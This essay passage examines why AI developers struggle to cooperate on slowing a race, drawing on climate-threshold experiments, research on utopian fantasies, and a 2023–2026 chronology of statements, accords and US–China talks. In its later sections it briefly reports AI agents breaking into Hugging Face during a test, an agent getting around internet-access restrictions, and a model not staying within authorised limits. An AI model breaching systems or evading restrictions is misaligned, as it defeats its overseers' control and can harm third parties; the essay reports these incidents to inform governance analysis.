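The costs explain why. With a known threshold of 150, each player's fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. Paying €6 to avoid losing €15 is worthwhile if the other nine have done their part. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it. The €0.05 payment brings that player's gain to €0.20, enough to cover the cost of a cheap chip but not an expensive one. If all ten players reason this way, they contribute 100 chips and almost certainly lose €15 each, even though each €1 chip would have been worth €2 to the group.

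In a 2014 follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty about the threshold. Groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

Nobody knows how capable a model can become before people lose control of it, which makes it harder for AI developers to cooperate. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers in a survey of more than 2,700 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These figures show widespread concern but give little indication of when a model would become too capable to control. A developer can always tell itself that one more model will probably be fine. Tests that tied particular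 capabilities to particular dangers could help developers cooperate by reducing this uncertainty, even if they did nothing to make the models safer.

Some kinds of uncertainty encourage restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to pause if they are less sure that superintelligence is possible, because cutting corners is then less likely to win them anything. Doubts about where the danger starts have the opposite effect, so a developer has the least reason to hold back when it is confident it can build superintelligence but unsure when it becomes dangerous.

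The climate game was also easier than an AI race in some ways. The players were equals with a few euros at stake, and nobody could gain by causing the disaster. Generous players could make up for selfish ones, since only the total mattered. In AI, one reckless developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are. But leading AI companies are far fewer than the players in a typical laboratory session, and their executives can talk, hire inspectors and remember who broke a promise.

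### Does imagining a good future make people work for it?

Psychologists have tested hope separately. *Functions of Utopia* (Julian Fernando and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of what happens when people think about an ideal society. In the first, people more inclined to utopian thinking were also more inclined to criticise their society and to want to change it. In the second, participants prompted to imagine a utopia expressed stronger intentions to criticise society and work for change. The third suggested that the effect depends on comparing the ideal with society as it is.

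Gabriele Oettingen's research suggests why the difference between a shared danger and a shared hope might matter. She and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women in a weight-loss programme for a year. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the rosiest daydreams about being slim lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative daydreams. With Doris Mayer, Oettingen later found that university graduates who often fantasised about getting a good job sent out fewer applications and received fewer offers. In experiments with Heather Kappes, positive fantasies lowered people's energy, measured partly by blood pressure. People seem to enjoy the imagined success and then feel less need to work for it.

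These findings are compatible because imagining a pleasant future on its own can make people relax, while comparing it with present obstacles can motivate them to act. A description of cured diseases and universal wealth that skips the transition leaves out those obstacles, so by that standard it is the wrong kind of vision.

It's harder to say how these findings apply to a race. Greater effort is good if it goes into inspections and treaties, but bad if it goes into training the next model sooner. A fantasy that sapped everyone's energy might slow the race, though it would probably slow safety research too. Fernando and colleagues measured what ordinary people said they intended to do about their own society, and Oettingen mostly studied personal goals. Companies have deadlines, salaries and shareholders to keep their staff working when enthusiasm fades. The studies are therefore more relevant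 to the public and to officials who could push for an agreement than to a company that already has thousands of people working towards AGI.

### What has moved AI developers

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies emerging technologies, was early to bring people together on this question, with a meeting on AGI and the great powers in 2018 and another on cooperation in 2019. Avoiding a dangerous race was a central reason for both. The participants couldn't bind any company or government, and the number of competitors grew afterwards.

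The leading developers publicly agreed on the danger in 2023. In May, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures were public, so each company knew that its rivals claimed to share its fear. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and more than 30,000 other people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause, but he founded xAI the same year.

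Recognizing a shared danger wasn't enough to unite AI developers, even then. The statement didn't specify how capable a model would have to be before it became dangerous, or what anybody should do at that point. It also did nothing to make losing the race less damaging. A chief executive could sincerely agree with it and still conclude that somebody careful had to win the race.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, cited the dangers of superintelligence and called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop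 superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

Critics replied with the usual argument that a ban would help rivals. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, about a month before the statement appeared. The statement called for a prohibition but offered companies and governments nothing if a rival ignored it, so critics only had to name one rival that probably would.

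Danger became a more practical concern in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. ANI reported that Musk replied, "Dario is right," and that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

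The replies fit the stag hunt fairly well. The first company took a step it could safely take alone, and a rival promised to follow. But that step was the least demanding of the three. Evaluators can find problems without slowing anyone down, and agreeing that the industry should pace itself doesn't determine who slows down or by how much.

ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Zuckerberg did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was responding to danger too, but he wanted each company to decide for itself when to stop. This could work for risks that mainly harm a company's own customers, but it works less well for risks that a company imposes on everyone, because the company then has too little reason to be careful.

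OpenAI also acted on its own that month. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI saw these problems without a treaty or a shared vision. It also had a commercial interest in avoiding another incident, so its conduct doesn't clearly show that fear for humanity drives companies to slow down.

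Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". To manage the dangers of superintelligence, the companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump had written earlier that month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records, and after the signing he still promised never to stifle AI.

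In the weeks that followed, four of the companies that signed the accord released the twelve large models of October and November. Without the new controls, some of these models might have been less safe, and the companies might have released even more. But the accord did not noticeably interrupt the competition. The clearest slowdown came at the end of November, when Anthropic alone put off its next training run.

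Separately, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Danger was the clearest reason for the incident channel, since neither government wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack. They didn't need to agree on a name for the talks, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

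Talking doesn't oblige either country to slow down, and the two governments' dispute over chip controls is a separate matter. But an incident channel could still be useful. If each government reported when its country's models had escaped their restrictions, and how capable those models were, both would learn something about where the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, groups that knew where the danger began could usually cooperate even when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be.
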